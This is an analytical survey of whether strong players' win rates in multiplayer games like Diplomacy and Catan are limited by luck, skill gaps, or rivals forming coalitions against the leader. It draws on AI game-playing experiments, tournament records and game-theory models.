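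Cases like these show that good players' solo rates understate how often they could win if they always tried to, but it's much harder to tell by how much. A player who takes more risks will sometimes lose games that would have been draws, and if everyone at the table takes more risks, some of the extra solos will go to other players. Some games also end in draws because a stalemate line stops a leader who badly wants to win.

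The best test would be games that reward only solos, with a draw counting the same as a loss. Cancelling drawn games, as one contributor to the scoring thread wanted, wouldn't be enough. Another contributor pointed out that this has the same effect as treating every draw as a seven-way draw, so players would still prefer a draw to someone else's solo and have a reason to stop the leader.

An organiser on PlayDiplomacy ran a series of solo-only games, and webDiplomacy has had occasional forum games without draws. Both sides in the 2020 argument had played in such games, but neither gave any results. Without a count of how those games ended and who won them, we can't compare them with the solo rate of about 20% in high-stakes games under draw-size scoring.

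## How the result changes as the skill gap widens

A lone player wins more as its advantage in skill grows. Programs that were better than most of their human opponents took about a quarter of the points, nearly twice the equal share of 14.3%. Against weaker programs, a lone player has taken half the points or more, and against six players who moved at random it won every game. But the weak programs couldn't talk to each other and rarely helped each other, so these games don't show how a very strong player would do against people who unite against it.

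Human records cover a narrow range of skill, but a program can play thousands of games against opponents of any strength, from near-equals down to players who don't understand the game at all.

### One program among six humans

SearchBot, a no-press program that played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, is the best documented case. Gray and colleagues first trained a neural network on the moves of above-average players to predict what a person would do. On each turn, SearchBot uses the network to list likely orders for all seven powers and simulates the next few turns. It then searches for a combination of orders that no player would have much reason to change, and plays its own orders from that combination.

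SearchBot's score share of 26.6% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so its true average was probably between 20% and 33%. The six humans in each game shared the other 73.4%, or 12.2% each, so SearchBot scored about 2.2 times as much as its average opponent. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players on the site.

SearchBot might have soloed more often if the researchers had been less ready to vote for a draw on its behalf. They did so whenever it had gone two years without gaining a centre, or whenever an immediate draw was worth more than its predicted score.

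SearchBot's wins also depended on what its opponents did. Andrew Goff, the three-time world champion, reviewed a game that SearchBot won as Germany and rated its play 9 out of 10. But he thought that the opponents defended weakly and that Turkey made a solo win likely by attacking Russia in 1907.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a stronger program, Diplodocus, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The program learned by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play so that it would also do well with people. The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six humans and one program, and the humans knew that one player was a program but not which one.

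Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% over 50 games each, both with a standard error of 4 points. The highest-ranked human scored 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points, and another scored 22% over 57 games, with a standard error of 3 points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these margins are too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

The tournament kept games short by ending them at random. A game had a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913. Under that rule, about half of all games would be over by the start of 1911, the year of the median solo in Burton's full-press email games. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended too many of the first 80 or so games early. The early endings probably prevented some solos and kept scores closer together, since leaders had less time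 to turn an advantage into 18 centres.

DORA, another program in the tournament, learned entirely by playing against itself. It was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but among six humans it scored 13%, about the same as an average player. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that a program trained this way doesn't learn how people usually cooperate. A large advantage against a single opponent may therefore help very little in a free-for-all.

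SearchBot and Diplodocus played without messages, so their opponents couldn't discuss how to stop them. Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in English, played 40 anonymous games with messages in an online league in 2022. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored over twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. A player who scores more than twice the average of the other six has more than 25% of the points. Cicero therefore did about as well as the programs that played without messages, even though its opponents could talk to one another. But they had no special reason to unite against it, because they didn't know which player was a program.

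Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which people knew they were playing against Cicero, and Cicero won 20 of them. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Cicero had 99 seats in total and humans had 69, so some copy of Cicero would have won about 14 of the 24 games even if all the players had been equally good.

Counting by seat is more informative. Each copy of Cicero won about 20% of the time, compared with at most 6% for each human. Most of these wins were probably leads rather than solo victories, because games usually stopped after 14 movement turns, at the end of 1907. Cicero's advantage seems to have come mainly from its moves, since it was only about half as successful as humans at persuading other humans.

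### One player among six weaker programs

Researchers often test a program by giving it one power and giving the other six to copies of another program. Paquette and colleagues did this with DipNet, which imitates human play without looking ahead.

DipNet won solo in all 1,000 games against six players who chose legal moves at random. Its solo win rate was 97.8% against GreedyBot, which grabs nearby centres but can't support an attack, and 74.8% against DumbBot, which follows simple rules for coordinating its units. Against Albert, the strongest program before DipNet, the rate was only 28.9%.

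A bigger gap also made DipNet safer. The other players eliminated it in 23.1% of games against Albert, 0.6% against DumbBot and none against the random players. With the roles reversed, a single Albert won 5.8% of its games against six DipNets, and a single DumbBot won none.

SearchBot is stronger than DipNet and did much better against the same opponents. Gray and colleagues report that SearchBot's score share was 69.3% over 25 games against six Alberts, and 51.1% against six DipNets.

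Two human experts, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 world championship, also played 35 games against each of three programs. They faced six copies of the program in each game and played each power five times. They scored 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation network that SearchBot uses, and 5.7% against SearchBot. Practice doesn't explain the decline, because with each power they played the weakest program first and SearchBot last.

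We can estimate how often the experts won outright from their scores. Most of their scores for individual powers are exact multiples of 20%, as we'd expect if they won some of the five games with each power outright and got nothing from the rest. If so, they won outright about 13 times against DipNet, seven times against the imitation network and twice against SearchBot. Their rate of outright wins against DipNet was then about 37%, well above the 10% to 25% that strong players probably achieve against other people.

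### Language models

Xu and colleagues recently built DipLLM, a no-press program, by training a fairly small language model on Diplomacy games. Against six DipNets, it won 25.2% of games and had a score share of 29.4%.

Before this training, the same model won no games when it had to choose orders for all its units at once. Choosing for one unit at a time raised its win rate to 6.7%, and the training then raised it to 25.2%. The opponents stayed the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that results improve with skill.

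DipLLM was only slightly better than Cicero playing without messages. Against six copies of this version of Cicero, its score share was 16.7%, or 20.2% when it could search ahead a little. The opponent is listed as DipNet in the paper's text but as Cicero in the table's caption. The caption is probably right, because DipLLM scored 29.4% against DipNet without searching.

DipLLM won 69.7% of its games in a pool with three general-purpose language models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), which were good at many kinds of reasoning but had no special training in Diplomacy. Newer general-purpose models can have trouble too. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.4 stayed on five centres, roughly the average for a seven-player game, for 13 consecutive phases. This is a single example, used to show the advantages of the paper's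 own specially trained program.

Language models have also played Diplomacy with messages between players. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Games ended by the game year 1925 at the latest. A player that survived until then without winning got about 25 points plus one for each centre, and winners got a bonus for winning early.

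The best model, o3, averaged 41.2 points, the score of a survivor with about 16 centres. The weakest averaged 29.4, equivalent to about four centres. Scores also tended to rise with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a general ranking of chatbots that measures ability separately from the Diplomacy results (correlation 0.65).

Changing the instructions could matter as much as using a better model. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions to attack and almost never hold its position. If its opponents were the usual six copies of Devstral-Small, all seven players had the same underlying ability. It seems a lone player can win most of its games by being more aggressive if the others are passive enough.

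Messages may have reduced the strongest model's advantage. Without them, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2, another strong model, but with them it scored only 0.65 more. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take centres from its allies. With 20 games per model, the change could also be due to chance.

DipLLM played only against other programs, and Duffy and colleagues leave games against humans to future work. These results add evidence about skill gaps between programs, but not about how people respond to a much stronger player.

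### A ceiling or a rising curve

The table below lists the one-against-six results in rough order of skill gap. The order is partly a judgement, because no single rating covers the humans and all the programs.

| Lone player's position | Lone player | Six opponents | Score share | Solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | DipNet | SearchBot | 0.7% | – |
| Behind | Human experts | SearchBot | 5.7% | about 6% |
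| Equal | Any program | Copies of itself | 14.3% | – |
| Slightly ahead | DipLLM | Cicero, no messages | 16.7–20.2% | 13.1–15.6% |
| Ahead | Cicero | Humans, with messages | over 25% | – |
| Ahead | SearchBot | Humans | 26.6% | 13.8% |
| Ahead | Diplodocus | Humans | 26–27% | – |
| Ahead | DipLLM | DipNet | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Ahead | DipNet | Albert | – | 28.9% |
| Well ahead | Human experts | DipNet | 39.1% | about 37% |
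| Well ahead | SearchBot | DipNet | 51.1% | – |
| Far ahead | SearchBot | Albert | 69.3% | – |
| Far ahead | DipNet | DumbBot | – | 74.8% |
| Extremely far ahead | DipNet | GreedyBot | – | 97.8% |
| Extremely far ahead | DipNet | Random moves | 100% | 100% |

Neighbouring rows aren't always comparable. For example, DipNet chose its moves more randomly against the human experts than against SearchBot, which probably made the experts' task easier.

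Overall, a lone player's chance of winning still rises towards 100% as their skill advantage grows. DipNet's win rate went from 28.9% to 100% as its opponents got weaker, and the human experts' score fell from 39.1% to 5.7% as their opponents got stronger. Nothing in either series suggests that a lone player's results level off at 30% or 50%.

A simple formula shows why the curve rises slowly at first. Under the Ghost-Rating system, a player rated *r* times as high as each of six equal opponents has an expected share of

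r / (r + 6)

In a two-player game, the same rule gives r / (r + 1).

| Rating relative to each opponent | Share against one opponent | Share against six opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 14.3% |
| 2 times | 67% | 25% |
| 6 times | 86% | 50% |
| 54 times | 98% | 90% |
| 594 times | 99.8% | 99% |

A player good enough to win two thirds of two-player games would therefore get only a quarter of the points in a seven-player game, even if nobody ganged up on them. The programs scored close to that against humans. A share of around 25% therefore isn't in itself evidence that opponents formed a coalition or that scores have a ceiling.

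The formula is only a rough guide. SearchBot scored 51.1% against six DipNets, which implies a rating about 6.3 times DipNet's. At that ratio, a lone DipNet should score 2.6% against six SearchBots, but it scored 0.7%.

The best evidence for a ceiling is that SearchBot, Diplodocus and Cicero all scored about the same against humans, even though Diplodocus was clearly stronger than SearchBot, the other no-press program. When Bakhtin and colleagues filled all seven seats at random from a pool of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, while SearchBot scored 7%. Without a ceiling, we might expect Diplodocus to have scored higher than SearchBot against people as well.

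But the two bots' games against humans differed in too many ways to settle this. The opponents were different, and Diplodocus's games stopped at random. Most of SearchBot's games used draw-size scoring, while Diplodocus's used sum-of-squares. Under sum-of-squares, SearchBot would have scored 30.9%, slightly more than Diplodocus. The standard errors were also around 4 points, so a real difference of several points in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

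SearchBot also scored 52.7% against six copies of its own imitation network, which had learned from above-average human players, but only 26.6% against humans. This is partly because imitation programs tend to play worse than the people they learned from. People may also be better at noticing a leader and responding, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

### Opponents that rarely worked together

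The main problem with the table is that the weakest opponents, random players and GreedyBot, can't cooperate. DipNet's near-perfect record against them shows only that it could beat six players who each acted alone. Albert builds alliances without messages, and DipNet learned some cooperation from human games, but neither could discuss a plan with the other players.

Paquette and colleagues measured cooperation by counting how many support orders went to another player's unit, and how many of those made the difference between success and failure.

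| Players | Support orders for another player's unit | Share of these that made a difference | Both, as a share of all support orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Humans without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| DipNet | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |

Humans who could talk gave each other decisive support more than four times as often as copies of DipNet did. The count covers support for any purpose, so it doesn't show how often players were trying to stop a leader. But it suggests that six DipNets are much less able to act together than six people who can talk to each other.

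Gray and colleagues noticed that even SearchBot sometimes kept attacking players it needed as allies to stop someone who was about to win. One reason is that it considers only a small sample of the possible orders, which may not include any that would stop the leader. The human experts' 5.7% against six SearchBots therefore probably reflects how well each copy played more than any skill at uniting against a leader.

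The games against humans are a better test of coalitions, but they cover only modest skill gaps. SearchBot and Cicero ranked with the better human players, and Diplodocus did about as well as the best humans in its tournament. None was so far ahead that six people would have had to unite from the start to have a chance.

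## Catan and similar games: limits set by luck and limits set by opponents

Some Catan programs have won about half their games against three weaker programs, twice the 25% expected among four equal players. There seems to be no reliable public record of how often the best human players win. Luck plays a much larger part in Catan than in Diplomacy, but nobody seems to have shown that it limits a much stronger player to any particular win rate. Opponents who hold the leader back could also keep that rate low.

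### The best human players

Colonist, a website for playing Catan, would be the natural place to look for win rates. In 2023 the user marcvander asked the site, in *Leaderboard/ranking of all players based on stats*, to rank players by the percentage of games they win, and Colonist marked the idea "under consideration". Even a public ranking would be hard to interpret without knowing the strength of each player's opponents.

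Championships have stronger fields but very few games. Almost 90 players from 60 countries and regions entered the 2025 world championship in Stuttgart (CATAN, 2025). There were four preliminary rounds, a semi-final and a final, so the winner, Kohulan Narendran, played only about six games. Another finalist led the last game for a long time, and CATAN attributes Narendran's comeback to luck and building a city.

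Six games are too few to measure skill well. A player who wins 35% of games against this field still has an 18% chance of winning none of the four preliminary games, compared with 32% for an average player, who wins 25% of games. The stronger player's chance of winning both the semi-final and the final is about 12%, compared with 6% for the average player. With a 35% record, a player needs about 90 games before a 95% confidence interval excludes 25%, which would take 15 world championships at one every two years.

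Repeat winners are better evidence. Burak Ozgur won the 2025 US championship in Denver against a field of 160 opponents, according to Denverite's *Nation's best sheep traders converge in Denver for Catan championships* (2025). If all the players had been equally good, his chance of winning would have been about 0.6%. In March 2026 he also won the Americas championship, taking the title from Bo Peng, the 2021 US champion (CATAN, 2026). Ozgur and Peng have therefore each held both titles, which would be a strange coincidence if only luck were involved, but we can't tell from this whether they win 30% of their games or 50%.

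Ozgur's good starting position in the Denver final made his three opponents wary of trading with him, but he still persuaded them to trade. So the record of that game reflects the combined effects of the dice, his skill and his opponents' decisions.

Peng describes an even clearer mixture in Colonist's *Interview Series 4*. In the final of a New York tournament, Peng had four visible points when an opponent offered two cards for one. Peng used the trade to buy a development card that turned out to be worth a point, then played a knight, built a settlement and won that turn. The opponent hadn't realised this was possible and expected to win on the next turn. Drawing that card was lucky, but Peng couldn't have bought it without the opponent's mistake.

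In the same interview, Peng estimates that the opening placements decide about 50% of a game. That figure reflects skill as well as luck, because players choose where to put their first settlements, although the board and the order of play limit their choices.

### Replaying the same board and dice

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Two games that start from the same seed have the same board and the same sequence of dice rolls. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, used this to measure how much the random parts of a game affect who wins.

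They ran 1,000 games from each seed, with equally skilled programs in every seat, and recorded how often the first player won. The programs chose moves by tree search, which explores possible continuations partly at random, so their play varied from game to game. If the board and dice made no difference, the first player would win about equally often from every seed.

In three-player games of Catan, the first player's win rate averaged 22%, compared with an equal share of 33%. The rate depended heavily on the seed, and for 95% of seeds it was between 4% and 56%.

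Goodman and colleagues didn't expect the first player to do so badly, and the result may be a quirk of their programs. Catan's publisher found only small differences between seats in several years of tournament results, with the second seat slightly ahead (quoted by jeromie, 2016, in the forum thread *Lords of Catan*).

The researchers also fixed the board and the dice separately. The table shows the range of the first player's win rates across seeds, excluding the most extreme 5% of seeds. Connect 4 has no random elements, so its 6-point range shows how much variation to expect from chance in sets of 1,000 games.

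| What stayed the same in each set of games | Range of first-player win rates |
|---|---|
| Catan, board and dice | 52 points |
| Catan, board only | 31 points |
| Catan, dice only | 11 points |
| Connect 4 | 6 points |

The board seems to matter much more than the dice, but the figure for dice is small partly because of the method. A run of sixes helps whoever has built beside a tile numbered 6. When the board changes from game to game, the same run helps a different player each time, so it hardly shows up in the first player's average. The dice have a larger effect in combination with a particular board.

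Because all three players were equally good, these results don't show that 56% is the most anyone could win from the first seat on all but a few unusual boards. A stronger player would presumably win more than 4% from a bad seed and more than 56% from a good one. Such a player is limited by the share of seeds from which no choice of moves would win, and that share can't be measured from games between equals.

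By a rough estimate, the seed accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in whether the first player wins. The rest comes from programs making different choices with the same board and dice rolls. For a player who wins a fraction *p* of games, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.17 when *p* is 22%. A range of 52 points across 95% of seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 13 points between seeds, or a variance of 0.018, which is about a tenth of 0.17.

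Skill can't account for all of that remainder. Two settlements may look equally good. If the next ten rolls favour one of them, the choice decides the game, even though no player could have known which to pick. But the estimate suggests that few seeds determine the result by themselves, at least between players as good as these programs.

Luck also affects results more as players improve. When the Catan programs moved at random, the seed had no effect, because they wasted their advantages. In most of the other games that Goodman and colleagues tested, the seed mattered more when all the players had longer to think. The board may therefore affect results more at a world championship than in a casual game.

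### Programs against three opponents

Researchers have tested how much a skill advantage helps in Catan by having one program play against three copies of a weaker one. The weaker program is usually JSettlers, which is free and follows hand-written rules.

A tree search by Szita and colleagues played a version of Catan with no hidden information against three JSettlers players. It won 27% of its games with 1,000 simulations and 49% with 10,000, according to *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network* (Gendre and Kaneko, 2020).

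Driss and Cazenave, in *Deep Catan*, tested a smaller advantage in four-player games with the normal hidden information but no trading between players. One tree search ran twice as many simulations as each of its three opponents. It won 35%, 28%, 31.5% and 29.5% of games in four 200-game matches at different levels of search. Overall, it won 248 of 800 games, or 31% (95% interval: 28% to 34%).

We can compare these two experiments using the Ghost-Rating formula. At a table of four, a player's expected share is r / (r + 3), where *r* is again the player's rating divided by each opponent's.

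A win rate of 31% corresponds to a rating about 1.35 times that of each opponent. Multiplying the number of simulations by ten is the same as doubling it 3.3 times, so if each doubling multiplies the rating by 1.35, the tenfold increase should multiply it by about 2.7. A program that wins 27% of its games has a rating 1.11 times that of each opponent. Multiplying 1.11 by 2.7 gives 3.0, which corresponds to a win rate of 50%. The tree search won 49%.

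The agreement is closer than we should expect, since the two experiments used different opponents and rules. But it suggests that the win rate kept rising steadily with extra skill until it reached about 50%. If the pattern continued, another tenfold increase in search would bring the win rate to about 72%. A win rate that levelled off well below that would suggest that luck limits it, although it could also mean that more search had stopped improving the program's play.

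Trading can be worth just as much. Two other groups each replaced only JSettlers's trading decisions with learned ones, then played the modified program against three ordinary copies. According to Gendre and Kaneko, one version won 49% of its games and the other 52%, so better trading alone roughly doubled the program's win rate.

People might have been much harder to exploit. A trade needs two willing players, and human opponents who noticed who was benefiting could have stopped trading with the leader. Good trading won half the games against opponents with fixed habits, but we don't know how much of that advantage would remain against people.

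The remaining Catan experiments are less informative about four-player games. Gendre and Kaneko's own program beat JSettlers, but in two-player games and without trading. In *Agents of Change*, Belle, Barnes and colleagues (2025) also used two-player games, testing language models against a conventional search program called AlphaBeta. Over ten games per setup, their agents averaged between 2.5 and 7.2 of the ten points needed to win, compared with 2.3 for a player that moved at random.

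The best of them, Claude 3.7, averaged 3.7 points with a simple prompt and 7.2 after a second agent rewrote the prompt over ten rounds. These models are now old, and the figures mainly show how much the setup affected the results.

### Newer language models in similar games

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, tested much newer models in ten other board games. Eurogames are strategy games like Catan, in which players build up resources and can score in several ways. The games tested had three players and no negotiation, so a player could obstruct the leader through moves but couldn't ask the third player to help.

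Zhang and colleagues score players by the share of opponents they finish ahead of. The best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol running in a program called OpenCode, finished ahead of 75.6% of its opponents on average. In a three-player game, second place beats one of two opponents, so an agent that never won could score at most 50%. To average 75.6%, the best agent must have come first or tied for first in at least 51% of its games, compared with 33% if all three players won equally often.

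The lead could be much larger in individual titles. The same model in a different program, Codex, scored 95.8% in both *Ark Nova* and *Brass: Birmingham*. It played only 12 games of each, so it finished first or tied for first in at least 11 of the 12.

The gap between the best and worst agents varied widely across the ten games. Scores ranged from 4.2% to 95.8% in *Ark Nova*, but only from 20.8% to 75% in *7 Wonders*. A typical match of *Ark Nova* involved 473 decisions, compared with 54 in *7 Wonders*, so good decisions may have had more chances to outweigh luck. However, each percentage comes from 12 matches, and the games differ in many other ways.

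Much weaker players had almost no chance in any of these games, though luck may decide a game between players of similar strength. In a separate set of 60 matches, an agent that moved at random finished ahead of only one of its 120 opponents.

### Risk and poker

In Risk, players roll dice and openly attack each other. Friends of Risk, an online group, publishes win rates for its members. Its most active player, Arco, has won 33.7% of 410 games, so Arco's true rate is probably between 29% and 38%. The next two most active players have won 28.2% of 252 games and 25.2% of 226.

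These are long records, but the table doesn't give the number of players in each game. Arco's win rate is about a third above the equal share if the games had four players, and twice the equal share if they had six. Arco also plays the same group repeatedly, so opponents may have learned to attack Arco early. The record shows that a regular player can win about a third of these games, but not what prevents a higher rate.

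Poker is closer to a pure case of luck. Goodman and colleagues tested a two-player version in which each player started with 50 chips and the larger compulsory bet was 10, so a game often lasted only a hand or two. Depending on the random seed, the first player won anywhere from almost none to almost all of the games. The cards often settled the result, and coalitions played no part because each player had only one opponent.

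Skill affects results more over longer play. Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, class poker as a game of both high luck and high skill, because the results of single hands are arbitrary and players can keep improving for years.

Other researchers have tried to express this balance as a percentage. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) describes a method that fits Elo ratings to players' results and treats a wider spread of ratings as a sign that the game involves more skill. The method's inventors found that most popular online games, including poker, were less than 50% skill.

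### Telling luck from coalitions

Measures like this work less well for free-for-alls, because anything that brings players' results closer together looks like luck. In *Amount of luck in different games*, Board Game Arena player Hubajube suggested averaging the win percentages of the top three players in each game and comparing the averages. A low average could mean that the dice decide the outcome, or that opponents are good at stopping whoever is ahead.

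Gilbert and Wells have a more careful measure with the same limitation. They define luck as the part of the result that we can't predict from knowing who is playing. If O is a player's result and A is the player's identity, then

luck = 1 − I(O, A) / H(O)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the result before we know who the player is, and I(O, A) is how much knowing the player reduces that uncertainty. The calculation assumes that players meet random opponents.

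A game can be mostly luck by this definition and still give better players a large advantage. Suppose half the players in a four-player game win 35% of the time and the other half win 15%. Knowing which group a player belongs to removes only about 5% of the uncertainty about whether they will win, so the game is about 95% luck, even though the better players win more than twice as often as the others.

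Gilbert and Wells count dice, cards, simultaneous choices, a player's good and bad days, and the draw of opponents as luck. They do this deliberately, since their measure needs only names and results. But if everyone attacks the leader, strong and weak players end up with similar results, and the formula counts that as luck too.

To tell the causes apart, we need to change the game and see how the best player's win rate changes. The table also includes a third possible cause, that the best player is only slightly better than the others.

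| Change | If luck sets the limit | If coalitions set the limit | If the skill gap is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker opponents | Rises, then levels off below 100% | Rises, if weak players organise badly | Rises steadily |
| One opponent instead of three | Stays well below 100% | Rises more than the rating formula predicts | Stays near 50% |
| Nobody can see who is ahead | Little change | Rises | Little change |
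| Most wins over 100 games | Best player usually comes first | Others can combine against the overall leader | Best player often fails to come first |

The second row allows a numerical test. A player who wins 75% of two-player games has a rating three times the opponent's, and should win 50% of games against three such opponents. If the player wins only 35%, something about the larger table is lowering the win rate, possibly a coalition. If the player wins just 55% of two-player games, the formula predicts 29% at a table of four. A coalition isn't needed to explain that result, which could reflect either luck or a small skill gap.

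This comparison is imperfect because playing well against one opponent takes different skills from playing well against three, as the program DORA's results in Diplomacy showed. Driss and Cazenave point out that a Catan player with three opponents has less room to build and is more likely to lose good spots before the next turn.

Luck and coalitions are easier to tell apart over a long series of games. A player who wins 35% of four-player games, against three opponents who win about 22% each, will have the most wins in about nine out of ten 100-game series, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. The effects of coalitions may not cancel out, because opponents who know the running total can gang up on the overall leader in every game.

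Luck can't explain strong players' low solo rates in Diplomacy, because the game has no dice and DipNet won every game against players who moved at random. There is no comparable result for Catan. Catan programs have reached a win rate of about 50% against three weaker opponents, and that rate was still rising with more search.

The missing experiment could use Goodman and colleagues' method. Researchers would put a very strong program in the same seat on a few hundred seeds, against three ordinary programs that each play only for themselves. They could estimate the luck limit from the seeds where it almost never won. They would then replay the same seeds with opponents that refuse to trade with the leader and always put the robber on the leader's best tile. Any further drop in the win rate would come from the opponents, since the boards and dice would be the same.

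## Why rivals combine against a leader, and how strong players avoid it

Everyone who is behind gains if somebody stops the leader, but each would rather someone else did it, so coalitions against a leader tend to form late and are easy to split. Strong players therefore avoid looking like the leader, capture the hardest centres before anyone organises against them, and give individual rivals reasons to stay out of the coalition.

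### Leader-bashing and similar attacks

The game designer Lewis Pulsipher defines leader-bashing as "simply the tendency to attack whoever is ahead", according to Skeleton Code Machine's *Is kingmaking a problem to be solved?* He discusses it as part of a general problem with three-player conflict games, in which the two players who are behind usually team up against the leader. Calhamer got part of the idea for his game Diplomacy from the card game Hearts, where he had noticed that ganging up on the leader also helped the other players.

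Players attack or abandon each other for other reasons too, and these can look much the same in a record of moves.

| Behaviour | Who suffers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leader-bashing | Whoever is ahead at the moment | The leader may otherwise win |
| Attacking a known expert | A player with a strong reputation, whatever their position | The expert may get ahead later |
| Kingmaking | Everyone except the kingmaker's favourite | The kingmaker can't win and prefers one of the others |
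| Draw whittling | The weakest survivors | A draw among fewer players is worth more to each |

Leader-bashing moves to a new target when somebody else takes the lead. Rivals can also attack a known expert in the first year, when nobody is ahead, though anonymous games mostly prevent this. A reputation can also help an expert find allies. James finds that top players often ally with one another, and that a lone expert often has a choice of allies, partly because nervous neighbours want the expert to focus on someone else.

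The textbook *Characteristics of Games* (Elias, Garfield and Gutschera, 2012) calls this side of multiplayer games politics, and illustrates it with a game that involves almost nothing else. Each player has a pile of chips, and players take turns removing a chip from anyone they choose until only one player has any left. The only useful skill is persuading the others to target somebody else. Any game that lets players choose whom to hurt involves some politics, with a great deal in Diplomacy and less in Catan.

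### Who pays to stop the leader

Suppose a leader has N rivals, any one of whom could stop the leader alone. Each rival gains V if someone does it, and whoever does it loses c. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In Diplomacy, c might be a supply centre the same units could have captured, or a border left open to a neighbour.

A rival who acts gets V − c for certain. One who waits gets V for free, unless all the others wait too. If the rivals can't talk and are all in the same position, the natural solution is for each to wait with the same probability *q*, set so that acting and waiting are worth the same:

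V − c = V(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q^(N−1) = c/V, so the chance that nobody acts is

q^N = (c/V)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when acting costs 40% of what each rival gains.

| Rivals | Chance that a given rival acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 3, as in four-player Catan | 37% | 25% |
| 6, as in Diplomacy | 17% | 33% |
| Very many | Near zero | 40% |

Adding rivals makes it more likely that nobody stops the leader, because each has more people to leave the job to. How much a rival loses by acting matters even more. With six rivals, the chance that nobody acts is 6% if acting loses a rival a tenth of what they gain from stopping the leader, and 77% if it loses them four fifths. In Catan a rival often loses very little, since a player who rolls a 7 has to move the robber anyway and may as well put it on the leader's best tile. In Diplomacy a campaign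 against the leader can take game years and use most of a player's units.

In *Wielding Too Much Power*, McLachlin describes a game in which the burden of stopping the leader fell unevenly. Playing Russia, he had ten centres by the autumn of 1903, and Germany and Italy organised a five-power alliance against him. Russia fell to seven centres within a year. France had no units near Russia and contributed only by leaving Germany and Italy alone. It used the time to conquer England, and by 1906 it had ten centres and was the strongest power on the board. Germany kept attacking Russia without gaining anything until France turned on it in 1907. Italy and Russia then formed a stalemate line just in time to force a three-way draw.

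The formula describes a single decision, but rivals in a real game can wait a turn to see whether somebody else acts. They are therefore more likely to delay than to do nothing. Rivals also differ in how much they gain by acting. The leader's next victim has more to gain than a power on the far side of the board, so it has less reason to wait for a volunteer.

### When several players have to act

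One player usually can't stop a Diplomacy leader alone, which makes it much harder for rivals to coordinate without talking. Suppose at least two of the six rivals must act, and each who does loses 40% of what they would gain from stopping the leader, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Acting is then worthwhile only if exactly one of the other five also acts. Even in the best equilibrium where all six act with the same probability, each acts only about 24% of the time and the attempt fails 56% of the time.

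If three must act, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to wait. A rival's help then makes a difference only when exactly two of the other five act, and the chance of that is never more than 35%. It would have to be at least 40% to justify what the rival gives up by helping.

Players can solve this by talking. If it takes three players to stop the leader and exactly three agree to do it, each knows that the leader will win if any of them backs out, so keeping the promise is in their own interest. They still have to agree on which three will act, and trust each other to do it. Adding a fourth player as insurance brings back the temptation to do nothing, because the other three could stop the leader alone.

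According to an end-game lecture from PlayDiplomacy, the defenders have a harder job than the leader because they have to coordinate, and failed defences decide more end-games than brilliant attacks. The lecture recommends that one defender act as the alliance's "general". James thinks one or two powers can hold a line of 17 centres more easily than three or four. With more players, somebody is more likely to write a wrong order, refuse to let an ally's unit through or keep units back in case an ally attacks.

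Rivals who combine against a leader also have to forgive each other. *The Grand Alliance*, a strategy article on stopping a leader, points out that they have usually spent the game fighting and distrusting one another. Some may let the leader win out of revenge, loyalty, admiration or apathy.

### Alliance dilemmas

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied the same problem in games where one player's gain is always somebody else's loss. They define an alliance dilemma as a situation in which two players would both do better by cooperating against the rest, but each could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner (greed), would lose by cooperating alone (fear), or both.

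A simple three-player game called Odd One Out illustrates this. Each player secretly picks 0 or 1. A player who picks differently from the other two wins the whole prize, and if all three pick the same number, they share it equally. Suppose one player always picks 0. That player wins if the other two both pick 1, but if one of them switches to 0 to prevent this, the other one wins. If those two use the same strategy, the best they can do is each pick 0 three quarters of the time, which gives each of them three eighths of the prize on average. Hughes and colleagues found that learning programs playing as those two tended to end up both picking 1 every time and getting nothing.

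In Matching, a three-player game, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two share the prize. Against a player who always picks 0, the others should both pick 1 and take half each. But a player who picks 1 alone gets nothing, so the programs learned to pick 0 and accept a third of the prize each.

These dilemmas seem to be common. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random games of this type and found that 54% contained at least one.

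They then trained programs on a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on each turn a player gives one away or throws one out. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins. Two players who swap chips can beat the third and share the prize, but each would do better still by accepting gifts and giving nothing back. Three programs learning independently stopped giving altogether, which led to a three-way draw. A program did learn to give when the researchers replaced one of the others with a partner that copied the program's behaviour.

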